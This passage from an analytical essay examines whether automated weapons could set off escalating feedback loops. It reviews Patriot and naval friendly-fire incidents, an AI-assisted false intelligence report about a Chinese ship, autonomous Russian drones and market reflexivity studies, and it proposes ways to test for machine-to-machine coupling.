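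The Army then put its Patriots on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's software reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack, apparently without realizing that it was in an automatic mode and would fire at once. The Patriot missile hit a nearby Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Some accounts say instead that the operator approved the shot, but they agree that the software's report was false.

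The Patriots fired in only 11 engagements during the invasion, so the two mistakes made up 18% of the total. Yet the software may have been wrong very rarely. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, and 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. In two million observations, two mistakes would be an error rate of one in a million. Even that rate would make a large share of the engagements mistaken, because friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles. A border patrol in peacetime would face a similar problem, because almost everything its sensors detected would be harmless.

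No enemy machine set off the Patriot in either case, and nothing fired back. But the day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. A machine's mistaken reaction had provoked an attack on that machine, and those are the first two steps of a loop. The exchange stopped there because the pilot and the battery were on the same side and the radar was gone.

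### Other cases of mistaken fire

An earlier accident began with a real enemy missile, an anti-ship Silkworm that Iraq fired toward American and British warships off Kuwait on 25 February 1991. In the usual account, the battleship Missouri launched a cloud of metal strips to confuse the missile's radar, and an automatic gun on the frigate Jarrett targeted the cloud. The gun fired a burst, and several rounds hit the Missouri but killed no one. The missile set off a chain of reactions from one American ship to another, but those reactions did not in turn cause the Iraqis to react.

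Enemy fire also made an error more likely on 22 December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets for anti-ship missiles. They shot down one, whose aviators ejected, and narrowly missed the other, according to Task & Purpose. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that American forces were fighting, had responded to American strikes sooner than expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy reassigned some strike aircraft to defend against incoming drones and missiles. The data network that shares aircraft positions was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. Sailors on the cruiser wrongly believed that the network and the identification system were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed.

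The crew of the lost jet also misread the situation. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot at first thought the cruiser's missile was meant for a Houthi drone or cruise missile. If one navy's ship and aircraft can misunderstand each other this badly, opposing forces are likely to misunderstand each other even more. But the incident was not a feedback loop, because the mistaken shots gave Houthi systems nothing to react to.

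Even allies can have trouble establishing who fired. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that after the 2026 incident, anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, while most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. A weapon that retaliated automatically would have to identify who fired within seconds, and from the enemy's side of the front.

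### The Chinese ship

An enemy's forces were even less involved when the American military nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

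Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes what CNN's sources said about the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard report, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying evidence and stopped the operation.

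The story rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source's claim that the episode almost started a war is also hard to assess, because China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

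No Chinese machine took part, so the case isn't evidence that opposing machines react to each other. It does show how software can remove a natural check on errors. Readers may take a report's format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the evidence, but in this case AI produced both the error and the format.

### Drones without antennas

The drones Russia used to attack Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 come closer to the weapons in the warning. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think nobody was steering them. About six flew together without transmitting radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each contained a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

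People had still chosen where to send the drones. According to Meduza, the experts believe that an operator programs a drone to fly to a place such as a gas station. When the drone arrives, its software searches for the kind of object it has learned to recognize, such as a propane tank, and the drone attacks it. This account comes from officials and investigators on one side of the war. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article.

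The target in the attack Meduza describes was a propane tank, so no machine reacted to another. The drone's lack of an antenna both raises and lowers the risk of escalation. Operators can't recall such a drone, but other drones also can't order it to join a fight, and an enemy can't provoke it by jamming its radio link. The border-patrol drones in Scharre's scenario, which may fire when an enemy jams them, would be much more closely coupled to the enemy.

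A long war also makes secrets harder to keep. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read the object-recognition software in the wreckage because it was unencrypted. Anyone who knows which objects a drone attacks can build decoys for it. Enemies who fight every day and collect each other's wreckage learn about each other somewhat as traders do, so the claim that opposing systems rarely meet applies mainly to rivals at peace. Those are also the rivals who could start a war by accident, since countries already at war can only widen theirs.

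### Machines that did compete

Machines reacted to opposing machines in a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Without human help, seven automated systems searched the same programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. The contest showed that software can attack and defend against other software for hours on its own. But DARPA provided conditions that a real conflict lacks, including identical programs, fixed rounds and a referee that counted the points. An attack earned points and didn't automatically provoke a larger one.

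| Incident | What set off the automated system | Did an enemy's machine answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bekaa Valley, 1982 | Syrian radars, which attracted Israeli missiles | No, the radars were destroyed |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | An American decoy, launched against an Iraqi missile | No |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | A friendly aircraft | No |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A false signal | No |
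| Patriot and F-16, 2003 | A friendly aircraft | No, an American pilot did |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly aircraft, during an enemy attack | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | An analyst's question | No |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A preset place and type of object | No |

The individual steps of a loop therefore exist. Weapons home in on enemy radars, automatic guns fire at decoys, and false alarms lead to real shots. But in none of these incidents did one side's automated attack trigger an automated attack by the other, which then triggered a third. That weakens the claim that such loops are already a common danger. It is weaker evidence about the future, because until recently few forces had weapons that could take part in a loop, and governments may keep exchanges between their cyber defenses secret.

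### What would show that the coupling exists

Researchers can look for such a loop in a market by using the times of price changes to estimate how many further changes each one triggers on average, a quantity similar to *r* in the model. Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette did this for the E-mini in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2012). Their estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 after 2007, which suggests that automation had made the market react more to itself.

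Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disagreed in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2013). They allowed for reactions after much longer delays and found a value that stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. If they are right, automation made the reactions faster without making them stronger.

The clearest sign that opposing weapons react to each other would be a regular delay between attacks, too short for a person to have approved the reply. In 2010, SPY orders responded to E-mini prices with this kind of delay. If each side's attacks repeatedly followed the other's within a second, the weapons would be reacting to each other. A rise in attacks on both sides would not be enough to show this, since a new offensive or a change in the weather could make both sides fire more. The danger would depend on the size of the replies.

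A second test would be to turn one system off. If the other side immediately attacked less, its earlier attacks were probably reactions to that system. Commanders wouldn't do this in battle for the sake of research, but networks and weapons break down on their own, and researchers could look for the same drop in attacks after those failures.

These tests need records from both sides, which enemies won't share. An internet company that carried both sides' traffic might see enough of a cyber exchange to run them. Allies could test their drones against each other without revealing the software beforehand, and count how often one automatic response led to another. That would show whether loops can arise between systems built separately, but not how a real enemy's systems would behave.

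Ukraine may provide the first combat evidence of whether opposing weapons react to each other. Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Ukrainian officials, and Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, once predicted that algorithms would compete against each other within 20 years. So far, people on both sides have mostly chosen the targets, and software has only locked on to them at the end of the flight. Drones would be reacting to each other as trading programs do if one attacked because an enemy drone had attacked first, and its attack then set off another. If both armies used large numbers of drones able to do this at close range for a year and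 no such chains appeared, the case that a flash war could happen would be considerably weaker.
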